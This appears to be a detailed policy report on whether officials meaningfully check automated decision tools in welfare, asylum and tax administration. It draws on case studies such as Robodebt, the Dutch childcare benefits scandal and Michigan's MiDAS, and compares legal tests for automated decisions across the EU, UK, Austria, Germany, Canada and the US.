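Suppose officials override 100 of 10,000 outputs, and the recheck finds that 70 of the overrides were justified. It also finds errors in 40 of 500 sampled acceptances, or 8%, so about 792 of the 9,900 accepted outputs were wrong. Officials therefore caught 70 of the tool's roughly 862 errors, or 8%. Rechecking only the overrides would not have revealed the errors officials accepted, and neither would Nevada's plan to investigate only disagreements.

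The people rechecking decisions should not know what the tool produced or what the first official decided, or they may defer as well. Nevada's 90% requirement may be weak for this reason: if state workers read the tool's argument before judging whether a ruling is correct, they may accept the same persuasive mistakes that a referee would. The department tested the tool on old appeals, which offer a fairer comparison because a referee had ruled on each one without seeing a draft. The old rulings can contain errors too, so someone has to examine the disagreements rather than count each one against the tool.

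The Home Office checks IPIC once a year, using random samples of data from its rules. These checks may reveal a faulty rule, but the department would also have to record what staff do with the tool's suggestions to find out whether they reject the faulty ones.

Planting errors, which the asylum pilots could have done, measures officials' vigilance more directly. Once a tool is in daily use, the agency can do this by mixing closed cases with known faults into the ordinary queue. The faults should resemble the tool's real ones. For Nevada, they would include both a plausible but wrong section of law and a document missing from the findings, because an official may be good at spotting one and poor at the other. The test should also include correct outputs, since an official who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

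The test needs enough planted errors to give a precise estimate. If officials catch 6 of 10, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range is roughly 50% to 70%. The agency should also plant errors in only a small share of drafts. If one draft in three is faulty, officials will soon learn to check more carefully than they normally do, and the test will overstate what they catch. If the agency plants errors in live cases, someone has to remove them before the decision reaches the claimant.

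Neither method measures how much the tool changes outcomes. To measure that, an agency can have a second official decide the same cases from the full file without seeing the tool's output. Two officials will sometimes disagree anyway, so the agency needs to compare decisions across many cases. Suppose the tool recommends denial in 200 appeals, and referees who see the recommendation deny 95% of them while referees who don't see it deny 80%. The recommendation then appears to account for 15 percentage points of the denials, give or take about six for chance, and in those appeals the tool has come close to making the decision, although a referee signed each ruling.

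The comparison doesn't show which group was right, and the tool may have corrected mistakes that unaided referees would have made. A panel could review the appeals where the two referees disagreed. The method also works for a summary that recommends nothing, such as Brandt's.

The main obstacle is the time a second referee would need. In Nevada, that referee would have to watch or read a hearing that can last five hours, so the department could do this only for a sample of appeals. It would take less time to have referees record their own result in a random sample of appeals before they see the tool's draft. The department would keep most of the time saving on those appeals, because the tool could still write the ruling.

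## What inquiries found when official checks failed

Few agencies have published rechecks that show how many of a tool's errors their officials catch. After a scandal, an inquiry can sometimes reconstruct what officials did, because it can demand internal papers and question witnesses. Inquiries, auditors and regulators have examined three systems that predate language models: Robodebt in Australia, the risk model in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and MiDAS, the software that ran Michigan's unemployment insurance.

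These cases can't be used to estimate how often official checks fail, because systems that work without trouble don't lead to inquiries, and neither do systems whose errors nobody notices. They do show how a check can disappear, or stay in place but stop working.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use | 2015 to November 2019 | Risk model, April 2013 to July 2020 | Without staff, October 2013 to August 2015 |
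| People affected | More than 400,000 | Tens of thousands of parents and caregivers | About 20,000 falsely accused without staff, thousands more with staff |
| Officials' role on paper | Help recipients and reassess disputed debts | Review high-scoring files by hand | None in some fraud findings, a part in others |
| Officials' role in practice | Often none until after the demand for repayment | Review without knowing the reason for the score | Often missed errors from averaged wages |
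| Remedy | Debts cancelled, money repaid, $1.2 billion settlement | €30,000 or more for each recognised victim | End of automated findings, review of past ones |

### How averaging created a debt

Australia's Department of Human Services used Robodebt to find people who had earned more than they reported while on benefits. It compared their fortnightly reports with the annual pay that employers had declared to the tax office. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but an annual total doesn't show when a person earned the money, so the software spread the total evenly across fortnights. If the averaged pay for a fortnight exceeded the reported pay, the department invited the person to explain the difference, and it demanded repayment from anyone who could not. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, describes this process.

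Suppose a cook earns $13,000 between July and December, at $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, and then loses the job. For the next 13 fortnights the cook earns nothing, correctly reports nothing and receives $500 a fortnight in benefits. To simplify the real rules, assume that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. The employer's tax record wrongly shows the job lasting all year, so the calculation runs as follows:

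- Averaged income: $13,000 / 26 = $500 a fortnight.
- Supposed overpayment: ($500 − $100) × 0.5 = $200 a fortnight.
- Debt over 13 fortnights on benefits: $200 × 13 = $2,600.
- Debt with the 10% recovery fee that the system could add: $2,860.

The cook owes nothing. The correct dates would have prevented this debt, but they would not help someone whose weekly hours varied in a job that did last all year.

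*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes a woman who had the same problem as the cook. She had left a job in November 2010, but tax data showed her working there for the whole financial year, and the department demanded $5,874.53. It later reduced the debt to zero. A security guard with irregular shifts confirmed his annual pay online because the figure was correct, without realising that the system would average it. His debt of $3,777.43 also fell to zero.

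Glenn noted that averaging favoured some people. This could happen only to people who had been overpaid, since those who reported correctly had no debt to understate. Irregular pay was also normal among the people Robodebt targeted. Peter Whiteford, an academic who analysed government data supplied to the later Royal Commission, found that almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income from work, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

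### How the officer left the process

The department had compared benefit and tax records for years before Robodebt. It found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and officers investigated roughly 20,000 of the highest-risk ones. An officer would check the person's file, according to the Royal Commission's overview, which the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023) reproduces. The department could also use its legal powers to get pay records from an employer. Paying officers to do this for every discrepancy was too expensive, which limited how many people mistaken matches could affect.

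Robodebt removed that limit. The department planned about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17, 39 times as many as before. It stopped asking employers for records and made recipients responsible for supplying them, sometimes for jobs they had left six years earlier. If a person did not reply, the system applied the averaged figure. Some people had moved and never saw the letter, which did not include the compliance helpline's telephone number.

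Officials had lost much of their usefulness as a check before the process was automated. From July 2015, while the online system was still in development, staff applied its method by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. Requiring a person to handle each case would have changed little at that stage, because staff were already handling them with the same method. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, took the Royal Commission's basic message to be that there should have been a human in the loop. The manual phase suggests that the human also needed employer records and permission to reject the average.

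The woman who had left her job in November 2010 eventually reached an officer. She had uploaded bank statements and an employment contract, but the officer wrongly concluded that she had worked all year. Another officer told her that without payslips and a separation certificate there was "nothing (she) can do". The business had changed hands several times and she could not get either document. She asked the department to contact the employer, which it had the legal power to do, but staff told her that this was her responsibility.

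The Robodebt scheme wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023). Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* gives larger figures, $1.73 billion and more than 400,000 people, because it counts the debts the government raised rather than the money it collected. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process did not comply with social security law. The government then stopped raising debts from averages alone, cancelled the old ones and promised to repay what it had taken. In 2020 it also agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement with victims.

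### The Ombudsman's clean finding

Glenn investigated in early 2017, while the department had paused the system. He criticised the letters and the burden on recipients, but concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS [the department]". This was true only in the narrow sense that the software did the sum correctly. The department resumed the scheme and ran it for more than two years after his report.

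About 20% of the people who received a first letter turned out to owe nothing, and critics had called this an error rate. Glenn reasonably rejected the label, since the letter was a request for an explanation and not yet a claim of debt. It was more important to know how many of the final debts were wrong, but nobody did. The department told him it had not modelled how often averaging overstated debts. He suggested testing a sizeable sample, including people who had never replied. Such a test could have shown that the method was failing, whatever the department's lawyers thought of it.

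The other gap in his evidence was the lawyers' advice from 2014, which had warned that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that an official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for ministers in 2015. It made these findings on the balance of probabilities, but found too little admissible evidence to prove criminal offences.

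A reassuring inquiry is therefore only as reliable as the papers it receives, and the 2017 inquiry shows how wrong one can be. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended a statutory duty on departments to help the Ombudsman. It also recommended that agencies tell the public when they automate decisions, explain the process in plain language and make the algorithms available to independent experts.

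### A score without a reason in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to choose which claims for childcare benefit to examine. The model learned which signals pointed to error or fraud, according to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021). One signal was low income. DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud* reports that households with less than €20,000 a year received 82.3% of the 1,000 highest scores. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the share of such households among all claimants, but the authority acknowledged that it had used income as a risk indicator.

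Officials reviewed the high-scoring files by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they received no information about why a file had scored high. An official who knew that a family's low income had raised its score could have set the score aside and read the claim normally. Without the reason, the official knew only that something might be wrong and had to search the whole file for it. Anyone who searches a benefit claim long enough may find a missing signature or a small discrepancy in the hours of care, which can seem to confirm the model's score.

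Under Dutch law, such a discovery could ruin a family. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, found that flawed laws had erased the distinction between fraud and mistakes. Claimants were responsible for the accuracy of complicated information and faced high repayments and fines if it was wrong. Some of these flaws had existed for almost two decades and predated the model. Officials used the model to help choose whom to examine, but the harsh consequences came from the law.

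Neither the parents nor the reviewing officials knew what an accusation was based on, so neither could correct it, and the parents had far more to lose. Amnesty International found that the tax authority asked parents for more evidence but refused to explain which information it thought was false or what was missing. A parent can answer a request for the nursery's March contract, but not a general demand to prove entitlement.

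The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration in 2021 for its discriminatory use of data on dual nationality, and the government set up a compensation scheme. At least 20,000 parents received €30,000 or more from the scheme without good reason and despite officials' warnings, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). That report summarises the newspaper *NRC*, which relied on seven unnamed sources and internal emails and memos. If the report is right, the state accused families without good evidence, then had trouble establishing which of them it had wronged.

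### Michigan with and without staff

Michigan allows the closest comparison between decisions made with and without officials. The state's MiDAS system checked unemployment claims for fraud and could assess penalties. From 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, according to Government Technology, it made some fraud findings without staff involvement, on claims dating back as far as 2007. Staff had some part in the other findings. The state later reviewed both groups.

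Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the findings the state reviewed in the automated group were wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim results for the second group. The agency had reviewed 14,454 of roughly 28,000 findings and reversed 6,872, or 47.5% of those reviewed.

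Cases with staff involvement had an error rate about half as high, but that involvement may not explain the whole difference. Michigan was not running an experiment, so the cases that reached staff may have been stronger from the start. "Some level of staff involvement" could mean anything from a full investigation to one keystroke. The error rate for these cases also covers only about half of them, so the final figure could have been higher or lower.

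Nearly one in two fraud findings that staff had handled were reversed, which is still alarming. In 72% of these reversals, the agency had originally averaged quarterly wages, which is Robodebt's mistake over a shorter period. A person who worked for the first four weeks of a quarter and claimed benefits for the other nine would appear to have worked and claimed at the same time. If those findings had no other fault, correcting the averages would have left about 1,924 reversals among 14,454 findings, or 13%. Most of the errors that staff missed therefore came from assuming that wages were spread evenly across the quarter, which an official could have checked by asking the employer for weekly pay.

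People outside the agency could do little to fill this gap. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that in April 2016 Michigan's auditor found the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people of fraud. OPEN MINDS's *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reported that in 2014 the notices were so poor that people could not appeal in time. Appeals therefore gave little warning of wrong accusations, although the few that went ahead suggested a problem, since only 8% ended with the fraud finding upheld.

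The agency stopped automating fraud findings in August 2015 and says only trained staff now make them. The interim review suggests that this change will protect claimants only if staff also question the wage data.

### Aged care: a result that assessors must accept

Australia is again arguing about decisions calculated by computer, this time over whether staff may change them. The first dispute concerns Support at Home, which funds care for older people in their own homes. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, where an algorithm assigns one of eight funding levels. The health department insists that the algorithm is a set of rules and not artificial intelligence, according to HelloCare (2025).

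A May 2025 guide allowed assessors to accept or adjust the tool's result. Since the programme began on 1 November, an assessor who recommends continuing home support must accept the level the tool produces, according to internal papers in the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), released under freedom-of-information law. Assessors can still use the override function to recommend something different, such as end-of-life care or a place in a residential home. The department planned to monitor its use and to follow up with assessment organisations whose assessors used it for anything else.

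The government's main argument is that people with similar needs should get similar funding, whichever assessor visits. The department adds that the law leaves no choice, because the Aged Care Rules 2025 prescribe the criteria for each funding level. According to Egan (2026), in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, the minister, Sam Rae, told Parliament in February 2026 that the algorithm relies on what assessors record and does not replace their input. He is partly right, because an assessor who notices that a man can no longer climb his stairs can affect the result by recording it.

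Critics reply that the tool sometimes gives a plainly wrong result and the assessor can do nothing about it. Senator Paul Scarr's *Senate Speech* raised the case of a person with motor neurone disease who had sought more support. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the final system a fundamental betrayal of the group's intentions, according to HelloCare (2026). At a Senate hearing, independent senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were for if they could not override the algorithm. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports from the same hearing that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. That decision had therefore already been made when the May 2025 guide promised assessors they could override the tool.

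Consistency is useful, but an algorithm that overlooks a need will do so in every similar case. As evidence that the algorithm weighs needs correctly, the department cites the more than 22,000 trial assessments on which it is based. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed those data for the department and mainly judged whether they were fit for building a system that would run alongside funding assessments. It treated the possibility that a person would still make the final decision as an important limit on its opinion. Its review did not cover whether the system worked well enough to remove that person. It also found that few people had taken the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial. The trial data alone do not justify taking the decision away from assessors.

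Outsiders also cannot fully reproduce the calculation. According to an internal email from October 2025, the published rules describe the first two layers of the algorithm but omit the regression equations in the third, which adjusts for factors that complicate a person's care. Its writer thought independent experts could examine the algorithm, as the Royal Commission had recommended after Robodebt. An older person who disagrees with a funding level has 28 days to ask for a review, but cannot recalculate the level from the published rules alone.

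HelloCare (2026) reported that the opposition proposed a bill in June 2026 to restore the override. The department instead chose to let assessors reopen and amend a completed assessment, which The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* describes as a workaround. This helps if the assessor made an entry error, but if the entries are right and the result is still wrong, the only way to change it is to alter correct answers until the algorithm produces a better level. The department would then have data suggesting that the algorithm had worked, when an override would have shown that it had failed. A Senate committee is due to report on Support at Home in November 2026.

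### Disability support: approval without amendment

The second dispute concerns the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. In December 2025 Guardian Australia reported on an internal briefing to staff of the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA), which runs the scheme. Staff were told that from mid-2026 a computer program would generate each person's plan, and that they would have no discretion to amend it.

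NDIA's *a new way of planning* promises that "real people who are trained NDIS staff" will always approve plans, and that structured interviews will make budgets fairer and more consistent. NDIA's *Assessments and Budgeting co-design working group meeting December 2025* adds that the assessment tool is not a computer algorithm. These statements sound like a denial, but they can be true even if a model sets the budget. The assessment tool is an interview about 12 areas of a person's life, and a separate model could then turn the answers into a budget. An official could approve that budget without having any power to change it.

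Barrett, in *AI in the NDIS*, describes reports that officials who think a budget looks wrong must ask for a fresh assessment. This can correct the budget when the interview missed something, but not when the model gives too little weight to something the interview recorded correctly, because a second assessment would then give much the same budget. Barrett also cites reporting from March that internal papers described the July start as at critical risk, so accounts of how the system will work may not match what the agency introduces.

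The right to appeal matters more if officials cannot amend a plan. Georgia van Toorn, a researcher at the University of New South Wales, expects the review tribunal to lose its power to make a new decision, according to Medianet (2025). The tribunal could then only send the plan back for the agency to remake with the original tool. If she is right, a person could win an appeal and still get the same result. The agency's argument for consistency would be stronger if the tribunal could still decide a case differently, because its decisions would show where the model goes wrong.

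### What carries over to copilots

All of these systems applied formulas or scores rather than summarising claimants' stories, but some of their failures could recur with a language-model assistant. Dutch officials saw scores without reasons, much as the summaries in the Home Office's asylum pilot lacked references to the transcript.

Robodebt filled gaps in the evidence with an average and left recipients to disprove it. An official who sees no mention in a summary of Carol Brandt asking for other work, and assumes she never did, is doing much the same, though recipients of Robodebt letters at least had a figure to dispute.

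The problem of scale also applies to AI assistants, though probably to a lesser degree. An assistant that saves half an hour per case will not multiply an agency's caseload by 39. But if many officials use the same model with the same standing instruction, they may all miss the same kind of fact, whereas officials reading the cases themselves would have missed different ones.

The comparison with Robodebt is weaker on how errors spread and how an agency can repair them. Robodebt's fixed formula made the same mistake in every case, so once the government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could identify the debts that relied on it and cancel them together. An AI assistant's errors may differ from file to file. One summary may omit a text message, and the next may mention a doctor who doesn't exist. A database search will not find both errors, so somebody would have to check each summary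 against its file.

Robodebt often issued its demand before an officer saw the case. An official with a copilot has a draft to correct, and in Colorado's trial such corrections improved the drafts. But a fluent draft can make errors harder to detect. Michigan's auditor could see from the notices themselves that they failed to explain the accusation. A copilot can write a full and plausible explanation for a decision that rests on a missing fact, and an auditor would find that fault only by comparing the letter with the file. To repair such errors later, an agency would need to keep the summary the official saw, a record of which model version wrote it, and the source papers.

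## Statutory tests for an automated decision

After Robodebt, Australia's Royal Commission wanted agencies to tell the public when they automate decisions. An agency can do this only if it knows which decisions count as automated, and written rules define that differently. Some rules depend on what the official does, some on how much weight the tool's output carries, and some on what the tool is for. Two agencies under different rules could therefore use the same tool in the same way, but only one would have to give the claimant an explanation.

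### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Guidelines from European data protection regulators require human involvement to be meaningful, not a token gesture, according to LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on London local government. The guidelines reject a literal reading of the article, under which it would not apply if an official clicked "approve" at the end.

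The EU's highest court, the CJEU, took a different approach in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it was calculated, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

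Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The court held that "decision" is broad enough to cover calculating a score. The second condition was met because software had produced the score by itself. On the third, the court relied on a German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Because the bank "draws strongly" on the score, calculating it was already a decision about OQ.

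The court therefore did not have to examine whether the bank's staff reviewed applications properly. It was concerned that under a narrower reading OQ could not get an explanation of the result, because SCHUFA would have no duty to give one and the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, pointed out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks' behaviour. If banks had treated the same score as one item among several, Article 22 might not have applied. An agency therefore can't tell from a tool's design alone whether the article applies. Like an override rate, the banks' refusal rate is hard to interpret, because a bank that checked every application independently might have refused the same people.

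Where Article 22 applies, it prohibits the decision unless the person has explicitly consented, a contract makes it necessary or a law authorises it. Public agencies will usually have to rely on a law. That law must protect the person, at least by giving them the right to obtain human intervention, put their side and challenge the decision.

### The Austrian job-centre algorithm

Austria's courts have applied the SCHUFA ruling to a public agency. The country's employment service, the AMS, built a statistical model to estimate each jobseeker's chances of finding work, and planned to make its advisers use it from January 2021. The model used ten kinds of data, including age group, sex, education, health impairments and caring duties, and sorted people into groups with high, medium or low chances. It did not take into account motivation, debts, addiction or housing. Advisers were supposed to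 discuss the result with the jobseeker, record any disagreement and then choose the group themselves.

The data protection authority banned the tool in August 2020. It argued, among other things, that advisers with less time for each appointment might routinely adopt the model's result. A federal court lifted the ban that December because the final decision remained with the advisers. The court treated misuse by staff as a separate question from whether the tool was lawful.

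In *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, overturned that judgment two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling. It noted that the bank had the final say in SCHUFA as well. Guidelines and training might show that AMS advisers did not rely on the tool alone, but the tool could still be decisive in assigning a jobseeker to a group. The lower court therefore had to establish what else advisers would consider and how much weight they would give it.

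The CJEU was worried about a gap between the organisation that calculates a score and the bank that uses it. A job centre that runs its own model is in a slightly different position, because it can explain the model. The Austrian court applied the test anyway. That seems right, because a jobseeker put in the wrong group by a score is no better off if the job centre calculated the score itself.

The court also found that the statute governing the employment service (AMS) allowed the service to use personal data to assess people's job prospects, but did not authorise automated decisions. The AMS would therefore have needed another legal basis if the model proved decisive.

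On 1 September 2025 the federal court ruled for the AMS again. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), a summary by an EU agency, the court found that advisers kept full authority and could use additional information to override the model. The point about authority is close to the reason the higher court had rejected. The point about additional information is stronger, because an adviser who learns about a jobseeker's debts or housing has a reason to depart from a model that ignores them. But the data protection authority had stopped the tool before its nationwide launch, so there was no record of how often advisers followed it when they had to use it every day.

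Eurofound describes the ruling as supporting the tool's continued use, but The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports that the project has ended permanently because the AMS had to delete all its data. The authority could still bring an extraordinary appeal, so the legal question may remain open.

A later Austrian case limits what an individual can gain from the SCHUFA ruling. A man had asked a credit agency to explain his score, which a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) held that he had a right to this explanation only if the score had decisively shaped a concrete decision about him, and that it was not enough that it could have. The court overturned the judgment in his favour because the lower court had made no finding on whether the score had shaped such a decision.

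A benefit claimant can usually point to the refusal letter as a concrete decision. But a court would still have to find that the tool had shaped that decision, and the agency holds most of the evidence. Some claimants may therefore be unable to obtain an explanation of how the tool affected their case unless they already know how it did.

### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. The Act's main data protection provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *UK commencement of the data protection provisions* (2026). The new Article 22A, in the UK GDPR's chapter *Rights of the data subject*, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things,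 how far the decision depends on profiling, the use of software to evaluate a person's health, reliability, economic situation or similar characteristics. The parallel rule for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), covers only decisions with adverse effects.

The Act also departed from EU law, which prohibits solely automated decisions with significant effects, subject to exceptions. Britain now generally permits them, provided that the agency informs the person, lets them make representations and contest the decision, and provides human intervention on request.

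Britain's rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or political opinions. An agency that uses such data in a solely automated decision needs either the person's explicit consent, or both a substantial public interest and a basis in law or contract. Carol Brandt's claim depends on the condition of her shoulder, and asylum claims often depend on religion or politics. So the Home Office has a legal as well as a political reason to say that its officials decide every asylum claim.

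The Information Commissioner's Office set out what it expects of officials in a draft of March 2026, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making). The person involved should:

- review the decision while it can still change;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the authority and discretion to alter it;
- understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
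- take into account the relevant data behind the decision.

Officials should meet these criteria in every case. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement either. The ICO also wants agencies to record how a person was involved, which would help a court much more than a signature.

The last criterion matters most for Brandt. In one of the ICO's examples, a manager warns an employee about lateness after the clocking-in system flags it. The ICO considers the manager's involvement meaningful because the manager reviews the attendance data before deciding. An official who reads only the summary of Brandt's file has authority, discretion and perhaps good training, but has not seen the text message. However, the rules apply only if the system makes a "decision", which the ICO describes as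 a conclusion or outcome reached after consideration or analysis, and a summary that recommends nothing may not contain a decision.

The draft also excludes decisions where software only applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. That makes sense for payment cards but could leave a large gap in the coverage of benefits decisions. Robodebt's averaging was a fixed formula, and an agency with a similar one could argue that the people who wrote it had made the decision. But estimating someone's fortnightly income from an annual total is better read as evaluating personal information, which goes beyond applying a simple rule. The ICO could settle this in the final guidance.

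The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*. Another law firm, Edwin Coe, expects the final guidance later in 2026 (*AI and recruitment the ICO is watching*). The ICO will then use the guidance for a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Ministers can also make regulations, which Parliament must approve, defining when human involvement is or is not meaningful. A government could use this power to raise the standard, or to declare that its own departments' practices meet it.

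The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* says the critical question is whether a person can exercise real influence over a decision before it takes effect. Many employers told the ICO that their recruitment tools only supported decisions, but its evidence suggested that often nobody was meaningfully involved, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence of inconsistent practice. Public agencies have a similar incentive to describe their tools as decision support, because a tool that only supports decisions does not trigger the safeguards for automated ones.

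### The EU AI Act and the purpose of a tool

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies a system largely by its intended purpose, so its maker has to consider the classification before any official uses the system. The Act lists high-risk uses, which bring extra duties. For welfare, the list covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The entry for migration is broader and includes systems that help authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, and assess the reliability of evidence. A system that summarises asylum applications is therefore more likely to be on the list than one that summarises benefit claims.

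Being on the list doesn't always make a system high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Four kinds of task can qualify:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories;
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by polishing the language of a letter;
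- finding departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- a task that is preparatory to an assessment, such as indexing, searching or translating documents.

The maker of a summarising tool could plausibly claim the exemption for preparatory tasks in Article 6(3). But Brandt's summary was preparatory and still determined the outcome, so the exemption conflicts with the article's general condition about influencing outcomes. The article treats any one of the four tasks as enough, which favours the maker. The opposing argument is that the general condition would mean little if every early step in a case qualified. The maker first assesses whether the exemption applies and must document its reasoning, but a regulator or court may disagree.

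A listed system loses the exemption if it profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which includes evaluating a person's reliability. A tool that only condenses an asylum interview probably doesn't evaluate the applicant's reliability. A tool with a standing instruction to look for contradictions in the applicant's account may well do so. Two tools built on the same model could therefore be in different legal categories because of one sentence in the prompt.

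The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias, and must be able to disregard or reverse the output. Awareness is a modest goal, because experiments have found that people keep making these errors after training and warnings. An agency that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also tell people when the system makes or assists in decisions about them, so the Act can help a claimant even when an official has clearly made the final decision.

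The Act's list of high-risk systems has no entry for tax. It includes law-enforcement systems, but under the preamble, systems for tax authorities' administrative proceedings should not count as such. A model that selects income-tax returns for audit is therefore usually outside the high-risk rules. Those rules would probably have covered the Dutch tax authority's risk model for childcare benefit, because the benefits category applies regardless of which office administers the benefit.

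The GDPR applies to tax. Its preamble lists fraud and tax-evasion monitoring among the purposes for which national law may authorise automated decisions.

The duties for these high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, claimants in the EU who challenge a tool's role must rely mainly on data protection and administrative law.

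### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which applies to federal departments, covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers" in an administrative decision or a related assessment. A tool is therefore covered even when an official signs the decision, and nobody has to measure how often officials follow the tool's advice to establish that the directive applies.

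A department answers a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels of impact. The system may decide without a person at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. The level also affects duties such as outside review and explaining the decision to the person affected. A department can therefore acknowledge that a tool influences decisions without having to say that the tool makes them.

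The word "assists" is too broad. A program that opens a scanned page also helps an official to decide, though few people would want an impact assessment for it. Departments therefore have to distinguish tools that assist an official's judgment from those that only handle paperwork, although a tool that writes summaries can do both.

The American test for federal agencies is narrower. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with legal, material, binding or significant effects. The phrase allows for more than one such basis, so AI can be high-impact even if an official also considered other evidence. The memorandum presumes some uses are high-impact, including deciding requests for critical federal benefits and services.

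Federal agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who use it, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. The principal-basis test supports GAO's view that the IRS should list its three uses of one audit-selection model separately, since the model's score might be a principal basis for audits in one unit but not in another. The memorandum doesn't bind state agencies, so it would not protect Brandt.

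### German tax assessments and the case for automating openly

Since 2017, Germany has allowed its tax offices to issue assessments without an official's involvement. Under section 155(4) of the tax code, software can assess a return from the taxpayer's own statements and the information the office already holds, provided nothing about the case calls for an official. A taxpayer who wants a person to look at something can explain it in a designated field on the return, and that part of the case is then no longer fully automated.

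Risk filters pick out other returns for officials. Section 88(5) of the same code requires the tax office to send officials a sufficient number of randomly selected returns as well, and to review the filters regularly. The office must keep the filters' details secret if publishing them could endanger the equal and lawful treatment of taxpayers.

NEGZ's *Nach SCHUFA und AMS-Algorithmus* (2025), a German presentation, discusses Article 22 as a possible "show-stopper" for AI in public administration. For tax assessments, the legislature has used its exception for decisions that national law authorises. Germany's general law on administrative procedure is more restrictive, permitting full automation only where another rule allows it and the official would have no discretion or room for judgment.

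Section 31a of the tenth book of the social code sets a separate rule for social benefits. An agency may automate a decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the case, but it must take account of important facts from the claimant that the automated procedure would miss. Brandt's text message would be such a fact. In her case, checking her wages is suitable for automation, unlike judging whether she had good cause to quit.

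The argument for automating openly is that nominal review uses staff time but gives claimants little protection. If officials spend 30 seconds approving each of 10,000 simple assessments, that takes about 83 hours, enough time to examine 250 cases for 20 minutes each. If the agency let software issue the simple assessments, officials could spend those hours examining a random sample and the cases of people who object.

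People can also have more rights when an agency admits that a decision is automated. A British agency that admits nobody meaningfully reviews its decisions must tell the people affected and, if they ask, have a person reconsider the decision. If it can pass off an official's 30 seconds of clicking as meaningful involvement, it avoids both duties. In the EU, legislators also have to authorise automation openly, so they can debate where it is acceptable and what checks it needs.

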